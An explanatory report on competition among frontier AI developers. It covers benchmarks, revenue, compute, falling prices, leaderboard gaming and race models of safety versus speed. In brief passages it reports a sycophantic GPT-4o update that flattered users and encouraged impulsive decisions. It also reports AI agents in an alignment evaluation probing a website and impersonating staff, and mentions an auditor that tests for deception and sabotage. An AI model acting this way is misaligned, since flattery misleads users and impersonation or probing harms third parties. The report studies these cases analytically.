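# Competition among AI developers and whether firms can steer AI development

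## The firms, what they compete for, and the two claims

The companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models compete for users, revenue, computing power, researchers and the technical lead. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts during training until the program predicts text or completes tasks well. People arguing about AI policy often make two claims about this competition. One is that it forces developers to build better systems. The other is that no firm or government can choose how the technology develops at all.

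### The developers

A frontier developer is a firm that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. One common measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines more than fifty benchmarks (standard tests, for example in mathematics or programming) into a single score. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The table lists the highest score for each of nine developers among models released up to 2 August 2026.

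| Developer | Country | Best-scoring model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August 2026 | 156.4 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 154.6 |
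| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31 July 2026 | 154.4 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | 154.3 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 153.9 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.0 |

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind held the highest score on the index at any time between March 2023 and June 2026. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. By 17 November 2026, two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch also tried both models on real tasks from its own office, and neither met its standard for employees.

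### What they compete for

The relative revenue of the two largest dedicated developers has changed quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue projected over a full year) above $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year before. Anthropic's was $1 billion at the start of 2025, $9 billion at the end of that year and reportedly $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Anthropic's figure is inflated relative to OpenAI's because, when a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the whole payment while OpenAI books only its own share. Even so, Anthropic had less than a fifth of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2025 and caught up within nineteen months.

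You and Bye found that every dedicated model developer other than OpenAI and Anthropic had less than $1 billion in revenue, based on figures from late 2025 or 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Google and Meta earn most of their money from other businesses, so losing an AI customer threatens them less.

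Two launches in November 2026 illustrate the contest for customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, set the price at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text by which developers bill). Eight days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices, 20% below those of the previous Astra, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The dates alone do not establish that one cut prompted the other.

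Each firm also published results from a test that its own model won. Anthropic reported scores of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, according to The Geek's *Anthropic выпустила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI claimed a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, but noted that Fable's result left out nine tasks.

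AI developers need compute, or computing power, both to train models and to run them for customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion in 2025 on compute for training and research and $2.7 billion on compute for serving users, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. Spending has since grown several times over. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his firm would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI says is triple the 2025 figure.

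The supply of computing power has not kept up with demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) relays a rough estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) likewise describes an industry that spends at record levels but still buys too little compute to meet demand. Because chips are so scarce, when one developer secures capacity, less is left for its rivals. Developers also depend on their rivals' allies, and sometimes on the rivals themselves. Cloud companies own nearly all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and Google, which trains Gemini, sells access to Claude through its own cloud.

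Researchers can leave for reasons other than pay, and a developer can lose them by racing as well as by falling behind. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI towards systems that people could not control.

### How close the competition is

In July 2026 Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI traced which model had the highest index score on each day since the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* presented this as a sign that competition had become much fiercer.

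Lee counted models, though, so the count can include cases where a firm's new model replaced its own. A later edition of Epoch AI's table also contains 17 changes of lead, up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In eight of them one OpenAI model replaced another, and in the other nine the lead passed between firms. By the table's dates, firms held the lead for a median of about eleven weeks at a time after GPT-4's long run, and OpenAI led on about 86% of the days from March 2023 to June 2026. Each time a rival took the lead before June 2026, OpenAI retook it within twelve weeks. A newer but undated tally by Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, has 12 changes between firms since March 2023.

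Some of these leads are too small to mean much. GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0 in the July edition and trailed it by 161.7 to 162.5 in the later one. Both differences are well within the margin of error, and Epoch recalculates all scores as new tests and models are added.

Developers that release open weights, such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, are close behind the leaders. They publish a trained model's parameters so that others can download, run and alter it. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points, which is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it estimated a lag of three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives more recent figures of six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for a test of visual reasoning about furniture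 assembly, but these cover single skills, so they don't show that the general gap has widened. Kimi K3's score suggests that the gap has changed little. In mid-July 2026 it reached a level that closed models had first passed on 5 March, a little over four months earlier.

The true gap may be larger, because Epoch AI reports some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to the benchmarks more aggressively. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks (jobs a model carries out over many steps by itself) that generated Anthropic's revenue.

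### From training to release

A model first goes through pre-training, in which it learns to predict very large amounts of text. It then attempts tasks in reinforcement learning, and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. Developers also train for alignment, the degree to which a system does what its developers and users intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model of that name to investment in all three.

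Before release, the developer tests the model under its safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities the developer looks for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol "critical" for cybersecurity risk and "high" for biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Astra was also the firm's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI. In response, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters on dangerous requests, and it released both models.

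Developers often release models in stages. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to some organisations first, then to paying subscribers over the following days. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2.

Developers feel competition most directly between training a model and releasing it. A leading model has typically stayed on top for seven weeks, and four extra weeks of testing would use up more than half of that time. Losing the top score does not necessarily mean losing customers, however. OpenAI led the index from December 2025 to early June 2026, and Anthropic caught up with it in revenue over much the same period.

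### The two claims

The first claim is that competition obliges developers to build better systems. The argument is that users, investors and researchers move to whichever developer has the best system, and a developer that loses enough of them cannot stay at the frontier. Every frontier developer wants to stay there, so each must keep improving its systems. Competitive pressure is the loss of users, money, staff or lead that a firm expects if it does not match its rivals.

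The effect of competition depends on what counts as "better". Buyers reward qualities they notice and value, but they have less reason to reward a firm for avoiding an externality, which here means a harm to people outside the transaction. Competition can therefore raise or lower standards. In a race to the top, one firm's better practice puts pressure on the others to match it. In a race to the bottom, rivals lower a standard such as safety testing because each fears falling behind.

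The second claim is an example of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and human choice changes it little. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that present choices will barely affect which technologies people develop, in what order, or by what route.

Stronger competition leaves a firm less room to choose, so the first claim can serve as a premise for the second. But the inference needs two further premises. One is replaceability: if one actor did not do something, others would soon do the same thing. Without this premise, even if competition leaves each developer only one course it can survive, a firm could still change what the industry does by holding back and accepting ruin, if nobody else supplied what it withheld. The other premise is that nobody can impose a common rule, a limit that binds every competitor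 at once, whether by agreement or by law.

People inside the industry tend to accept the argument up to that last premise. Axios reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly see a race that they cannot safely slow on their own, and that they are asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He and others want pacing, which means developing AI more slowly than a firm could so that safety work can keep up.

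The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, replied in effect that governments are competitors as well: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If he is right, a common rule that covers only American firms would fail. A rule covering both countries might still be possible, and the United States might still have time to pause, given its average lead of seven months. That lead might shrink faster or slower, though, if the followers could no longer learn from a leader that was still advancing.

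Refuting the first claim would not refute the second, which also has support that does not depend on competition. For example, some discoveries become possible only after others have been made. Developers also pursue rival paradigms, or general ways of building AI, so it is an open question whether there is one course to follow.

### What it means to steer a technology

Steering is a deliberate choice that changes whether, when, or in what form a technology is built, or on what terms people use it. Alder, an invented firm used here as an example, knows how to make software that copies anyone's voice from a short recording.

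- Whether: Alder decides never to build the copier, and nobody else builds one.
- When: Alder holds the finished copier back for a year, until banks have stopped accepting a voice as a password.
- In what form: Alder builds software that speaks in twelve artificial voices and cannot imitate a real one.
- On what terms: Alder supplies the copier only to patients who are losing their speech, on a doctor's letter.

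In each case, the choice counts as steering AI development only if it affects more than the firm's own products. If a competitor releases an unrestricted copier a month later, Alder has steered its own product and delayed the technology by a month.

People debating whether firms can steer AI development often confuse pressure that makes an outcome more likely with pressure that leaves no alternative. If Alder would lose a twentieth of its customers by waiting, it is under pressure but can still wait, whereas if waiting would bankrupt it, it cannot wait and survive. An outcome can also be nearly certain across an industry even though no firm had to act. Suppose three firms each have a 50% chance of releasing a voice copier this year and decide independently. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. With ten such firms, it is 99.9%. Each of the ten could have declined,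 but one more refusal would hardly have changed the odds. A common rule could change them, because the ten decisions would no longer be independent.

The two claims also need different evidence. A single developer that held back and stayed in business, without anyone taking its place, would disprove the claim that there is no alternative. The weaker claim describes only a tendency, so one exception would not disprove it. Testing it means comparing how firms behave when their rivals are close with how they behave when their rivals are far behind.

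## Which qualities competition rewards

People who claim that competition forces developers to build better systems may mean several things by "better". A better system can be more capable, cheaper or more reliable, it can follow its user's intentions more closely, or it can do less harm to people who didn't choose to use it. Improving one of these qualities wins customers only if buyers can recognize the improvement, benefit from it themselves, and switch to the improved product.

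| Quality | Can buyers observe it? | Do they bear the consequences? | Can they switch to get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable | Yes, on work they can check | Yes | Yes, often within weeks |
| Cheaper | The price per token, yes; the final bill, only afterwards | Yes | Yes |
| More reliable | Common failures, yes; rare ones, hardly | Mostly | Yes, once they have noticed the failures |
| More obedient to the user's intent | Only where they can check what the model did | Mostly | Yes, once they have noticed the difference |
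| Safer for third parties | Seldom | Mostly not | Buyers can; the people harmed have nothing to switch from |

The evidence on switching is mixed. Fradkin (2025) found that customers take up new models quickly, with use settling within weeks, and that many apps use several models at once. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) also found frequent turnover among the leading models, but most firms concentrated their use on a single one. A low price alone does not make most buyers switch. Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace for many developers' models that handles just under 1% of the market. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens there, even though they cost six times as much as open ones on average. Those customers may have been paying for capability or reliability, or they may not have compared the alternatives.

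### What buyers cannot judge, and what they do not suffer

Economists distinguish goods by when the buyer can judge them. A buyer can check the colour of a coat before paying, but can judge a restaurant's food only after eating it. Buyers cannot judge the quality of some goods even after using them, and in 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni named these credence goods. Car repair is the usual example, because a motorist whose car runs well afterwards still doesn't know whether the mechanic needed to replace a part.

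Buyers can judge some qualities of an AI model more easily than others. Developers post the price per token, and a programmer learns within days whether the model writes code that runs. But the same programmer may never learn that the code has a security flaw, because finding it takes the expertise the programmer was paying for. Rare failures are also hard to judge. If a model makes a serious mistake once in 100,000 uses, a customer who uses it 1,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing one. When buyers cannot tell a careful product from a careless one, they won't pay extra for the careful one, and its maker has to absorb the cost of the extra care. Guarantees, reputations and independent inspectors help by giving buyers something easier to check.

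Better information does not fix an externality, because buyers may know about the harm without suffering it. In October 2026, during an alignment evaluation involving a company called Trajectory Labs, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, but did not reach any private data. A website owner targeted this way is not a customer, so they cannot respond by cancelling a subscription. Some customers do care about other people, and downloads of Anthropic's app rose after its dispute with the Pentagon, but customers can respond only to conduct they hear about.

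Suppose Alder, the invented maker of voice-copying software, has one competitor, Birch. Each has 1,000 customers, who pay $100 a year and cost $60 a year to serve, so each firm earns $40,000 a year. Alder can spend $10,000 a year on making its voices sound more natural. Customers hear the difference at once, and 300 of Birch's customers move to Alder unless Birch does the same. Alternatively, Alder can spend the $10,000 on a filter that stops fraudsters from copying people's voices without their consent. The filter saves victims $50,000 a year, but customers don't notice it. The table gives Alder's yearly profit.

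| | Birch changes nothing | Birch improves its sound |
|---|---|---|
| Alder changes nothing | $40,000 | $28,000 |
| Alder improves its sound | $42,000 | $30,000 |
| Alder builds the filter | $30,000 | $18,000 |

Alder earns most by improving its sound, whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. If both improve their sound, each earns $30,000 instead of $40,000, and their customers get a better product for the same price. In this case, competition forces firms to build better systems. But Alder loses $10,000 by building the filter, even though the filter is worth five times its cost to the people it protects.

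Alder would build the filter if an inspector's certificate attracted more than 250 of Birch's customers, or if courts made Alder pay more than a fifth of the victims' losses. Unlike the certificate, liability doesn't depend on enough customers caring about strangers.

### How fast prices have fallen

Price is the easiest of these qualities to compare, and by most measures it has fallen a great deal. Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest models that could match earlier models' scores on six benchmarks. The price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the score. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 40 a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and in December 2024 a small model, Phi 4, beat that score at $0.12 per million. The fastest drops came in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI was unsure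 whether they would continue.

Buyers pay for finished work, though, and the cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a programming task done by an AI agent takes about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single reasoning question, and the count varies widely from one run to the next.

The price per token can rise even as the cost of getting the same result falls. Epoch AI compared what it took to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, whereas GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each token cost roughly three times as much, but the number of tokens fell almost ninefold, so the same score cost about a third as much.

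Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore measured the cost of running a whole benchmark. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They say their figures are lower than Epoch AI's partly because they counted tokens, and newer models use more of them. Their period also leaves out the market's first years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and they had almost ten times as many models for each benchmark.

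Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate how much competition contributed to falling prices. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it, leaving little margin for competition to reduce. Prices of closed models fell only slightly faster than those of open ones. The researchers conclude that better algorithms, which cut costs about threefold a year, mattered more than shrinking margins. That probably understates the role of competition, because cheaper rivals may push a firm to look for better algorithms.

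*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline when prices are measured across the whole market at constant quality, not just at the lowest price for a given score. Zhu matched 21,024 list prices to a capability scale built from benchmark results. The quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval: 10% to 59%). Developers hardly cut the prices of models already on sale. The whole decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, and half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and the small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. The quality-adjusted price did not fall over the first seven months of 2026.

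Zhu withdrew an earlier result about the price per completed task because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's data cannot confirm or refute that estimate because they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of cheapest options.

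These figures all concern a level of capability that some model has already reached. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, contrasts this with spending more on a model's run until its score stops rising, and by that measure AI is getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest leading models rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point about long tasks. Over seven years, models grew about 4,000-fold in parameters and 100,000-fold in the tokens they generate per task, so the cost of their best performance may well have grown exponentially too.

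Customers content with last year's capability therefore pay much less for it, while those who need the best may pay more each year. The price gap can be very wide. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a data-analysis task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and at most $0.055 with Z.ai's GLM, at October 2026 list prices.

### The argument that competition produces alignment

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Will Rinehart (2026) argues that the pressure to release new models has given developers strong reasons to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor. One model holds realistic conversations with the model being tested to try to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery or help with misuse, and another model scores the result. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said this gave researchers an alignment measure "to hill-climb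 on", meaning they could change a model, test it again and keep whatever improved the score. Rinehart reports that misalignment scores fell sharply over 2025 even as models became more capable, with progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Rinehart draws his broader argument from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that nobody knows in advance which measures will make people safer. Society has to find out by trying things and correcting mistakes, and each correction makes the next one easier. On this view, a developer that stops because its next step might be dangerous also gives up the knowledge it would need to manage the danger. But this learning requires that people notice their mistakes and can recover from them, and neither is certain with credence goods or very capable systems. Rinehart acknowledges that the 2025 trend may not hold when models become ten times as capable.

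His evidence shows that alignment scores improved while firms were competing, but not that competition caused the improvement. Researchers who worried about misalignment could have done the same work in a less crowded market. He also treats xAI as an exception to the progress elsewhere, although it sold models in the same market. If competition had forced firms to improve alignment, xAI would have had to improve too.

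An older case supports his argument better. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, continued whatever text it received and often ignored what the user wanted. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version they had trained to follow instructions. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT to produce answers that the second model scored highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

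People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Alignment training improved answers for users more than a hundredfold increase in size did, and it cost far less. InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 when working from a given text. OpenAI made it the default for its paying customers.

The InstructGPT case is good evidence that the market rewards obedience to the user, but weaker evidence that it rewards safety for third parties. InstructGPT produced less toxic writing than GPT-3 when users asked for respectful text, but more when they asked for toxic text. It also showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias. OpenAI was under little pressure from rivals at the time, so the case is better evidence of what customers wanted than of what competition forced developers to do.

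Safety researchers disagree about whether such work helps at all. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* considers the objection that RLHF hastens dangerous capabilities by making systems more useful and profitable, but finds it unpersuasive, partly because simpler techniques such as imitation work nearly as well. *What just happened?* sides with the critics, arguing that people twisted the idea of "alignment research" towards boosting capabilities. If the critics are right, their argument supports Rinehart's claim that alignment is profitable but undermines his conclusion that this makes the race safer. If RLHF adds little to profits, InstructGPT is weaker evidence that the market demands alignment.

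### When firms improve the score instead of the system

Buyers who cannot test every model rely on published scores, so developers have a reason to raise their scores in whatever way is easiest. For several years Chatbot Arena was the most prominent ranking. Its visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model.

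*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests and found that the Arena had let a few developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score contains some luck. If 27 identical models each receive a score with a random error, and the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high.

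The large developers also received more of the Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about 20% of it, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may reflect a better model, but Singh and colleagues attribute most of it to the model learning patterns specific to the Arena.

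Correction was slow and came from a competitor. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena and noticed that one was appearing in unusually few contests. They complained in November 2024, and in December the organisers published a policy promising to sample models evenly. The researchers still saw disparities afterwards, and published their full analysis in April 2025. They asked the Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Cohere had a disclosed commercial interest in these changes, but an ordinary buyer could not have discovered the private tests.

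The problem extends beyond one website. Zhu tested nine of the benchmarks behind the capability scale. On six of them, newer models' results differed in a way that suggests the models had seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of models but reduced the estimated fall in prices to roughly 30% a year. A buyer could therefore use such scores to choose the better of two models but badly misjudge how much better it is.

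Users' ratings can also mislead developers. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, sycophantic models pursue people's approval instead of giving them better answers. The updated model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

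OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release a sycophantic model update. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model in training, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The update did well on its standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

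OpenAI corrected this fault far faster than the Arena corrected its own. VentureBeat (2025) reports that users complained widely before the company acted. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The flattering model was fully in place for about three days before OpenAI began to remove it. The company also promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests looked good.

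Flattery on this scale was easy to notice once millions of people were comparing their conversations. A subtler version might have kept its good ratings, giving a firm that followed those ratings a commercial reason to keep it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Competition can encourage either focus. A developer that expects to lose customers next month will care about what they like now, while one that expects to keep them for years has more reason to care whether its advice was good.

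### Whether more competition means more innovation

More competition may not always bring faster improvement, even in the qualities that buyers can see. *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship*, a 2005 paper by Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom, Richard Blundell, Rachel Griffith and Peter Howitt, examined listed British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. It measured competition by how thin profit margins were, and innovation by the number of patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell.

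Their explanation depends on what a firm earns before and after it innovates. Suppose two firms with equally good technology earn 10 each. If one pulls ahead, the leader earns 12 and the laggard nothing. A firm that is level with its rival gains only 2 by innovating, while a laggard gains 10 by catching up. Now suppose fiercer competition cuts the profit of level firms from 10 to 3 and leaves the leader's at 12. Pulling ahead is now worth 9, so level firms try harder to escape the competition. Catching up is worth only 3, so laggards try less.

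When competition is mild, evenly matched firms have little reason to innovate and tend to stay evenly matched, so in most industries more competition would increase innovation. If competition is fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead. Most industries then consist of a leader and a discouraged laggard, and more competition lowers innovation. This pattern may not be universal. In 2013, Aamir Rafique Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among American manufacturers, rather than an inverted U.

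The downward half of the curve applies to AI only if fiercer competition reduces what followers expect to earn by catching up, and followers respond by investing less. The first condition is plausible, since the price of last year's leading capability has already collapsed by the time a follower matches it. The second is less certain, because Google and Meta can draw on their other businesses, and dedicated AI developers rely on investors who are betting on much larger profits later. Anthropic spent more than it took in during 2025, so its profit margin that year is weak evidence of why it invests.

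The model also assumes that a firm that is behind must catch up before it can take the lead. In AI, a follower can learn from published research and open weights, or overtake the leader directly by trying a different approach. OpenAI and Anthropic are close enough to resemble the level firms in the model, which have the most to gain by pulling ahead, so more competition between them would probably increase innovation. But the curve describes how much firms innovate, not which qualities they improve. If Alder patented both its better sound and its fraud filter, each would count as one innovation.

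## Models of a race between developers

Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of what happens when developers can move faster by taking less care. Each model specifies what each developer can choose, what it knows and what it earns under each outcome. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can leave every developer worse off, as happened when Alder and Birch both paid for better sound, though in that case their customers gained. In the models below, developers compete by giving up safety, so outsiders can lose too.

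### Teams that choose their precautions once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

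A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, skimping on safety does little to help a team win.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε.

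- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the team gains se each time it wins instead of losing. The expected gain is εse/µ.
- With probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is above 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with the number of teams, n. A team with many rivals will probably lose, so it expects little benefit from its own precautions, but cutting them still raises its chance of winning by as much as it would with fewer rivals.

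Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to µ = 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

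The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak compensates by taking fewer precautions. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level, s, depends only on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up will therefore undercut the leader if s exceeds Δ/e, so the leader lowers its safety level to Δ/e. If e is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. A leader that is a full point ahead can choose complete safety without being undercut.

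Adding teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the winner of a large field is seldom weak. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

Later work has cast doubt on the result about information. *Information in risky technology races* finds that public knowledge of capabilities seems beneficial, at least in the early, uncertain stages of development. It also warns against relying too heavily on any one model, including its own.

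### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on safety slows a firm down, which makes it less likely to build AGI first, but it also lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hits every firm no matter which one causes it.

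Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues keep the industry's total resources fixed and divide them among more or fewer firms, which separates the effect of fragmentation from the effect of higher spending. When there are more firms, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in doom. This is probably partly because, as in the older model, a firm's own safety work matters less when another firm will probably win.

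They also find a critical market size below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. In larger markets, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda explained to University of Chicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that if others are racing, a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

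In an example with invented numbers, four equal firms race to build AGI. The firm that builds it safely gains 100, but there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 200. Even the winner's expected payoff is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so all four would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that quits while the others continue expects to lose 0.4 × 200 = 80. If it stays, it also has a one-in-four chance of winning a prize worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 on average, so it expects to lose only 80 − 0.25 × 60 = 65.

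A worse catastrophe would not change the firm's decision. If each firm would lose 2,000 in a catastrophe, quitting gives −800 and staying gives −785, so staying is still better by 15. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives the same cancellation for the timing of deployment. The loss appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player compares times to deploy, and a larger loss does not deter anyone.

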